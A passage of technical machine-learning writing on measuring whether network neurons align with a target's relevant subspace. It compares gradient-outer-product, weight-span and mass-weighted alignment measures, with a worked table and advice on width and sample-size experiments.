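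The average outer product of the output's gradient, which Kumar used, also depends only on the predictor. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can reveal $H$ even when no neurons move. The result is for a fixed kernel fit to a polynomial target on inputs with coordinates $\pm1$. If the part of the target up to degree $p$ involves every direction in $H$, and $H$ isn't concentrated on a few coordinates, slightly more than $d^p$ samples are enough to recover $H$. The kernel can still predict poorly with that many samples. For a degree-4 target whose quadratic part involves all of $H$, $d^{2.5}$ samples are enough to recover $H$, while accurate prediction takes about $d^4$. With $d=30$ and constants set to one, recovery takes about 4,900 samples and accurate prediction about 810,000.

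Some weight-based measures are also unsuitable for wide networks. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) defines alignment as the squared length of a target direction's projection onto the span of the input weight vectors. This makes sense for narrow networks with quadratic activations, where different sets of weight vectors with the same span can compute the same function. But $d$ or more random vectors almost always span the whole $d$-dimensional input space, so a wide network would get a perfect score before training.

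Neuron alignment requires a measure that doesn't let positive and negative mass cancel. One choice is the mass-weighted average

$$S_\pm=\frac{\sum_{\pm a_j>0}|a_j|\,\|b_j\|\sin^2\theta_j}{\sum_{\pm a_j>0}|a_j|\,\|b_j\|},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between neuron $j$ and $H$. Each average starts near $1-d_H/d$, and $S_+$ should fall to zero if the positive neurons align. The total negative mass needs to be reported separately, since the conjecture predicts that it vanishes. The table compares the two neurons that compute $|x_1|$ with the same network after adding the idle pair along $x_2$ from the beginning.

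| Measurement | Two aligned neurons | With the idle pair |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when only $x_\perp$ changes | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared gradient outside $H$ | 0 | 0 |
| Projection of the target direction onto the span of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| $S_+$ | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total negative mass | 0 | 1 |

Another test is to delete the irrelevant part of every input weight vector and check that the output stays the same. This wouldn't detect the pair either, and it would miss the misaligned neurons in the infinite network trained on $x_1$, whose irrelevant parts also cancel.

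An experimenter should also repeat the measurements at several widths, starting each smaller network with a subset of the larger one's neurons, as Glasgow and colleagues did. If $S_+$ levels off at a value that falls as the width grows, the finite width is probably limiting alignment. If the value falls as the number of training examples grows, the limit comes from the amount of data. A plateau that depends on neither would be evidence against the conjecture, provided training had run long enough.
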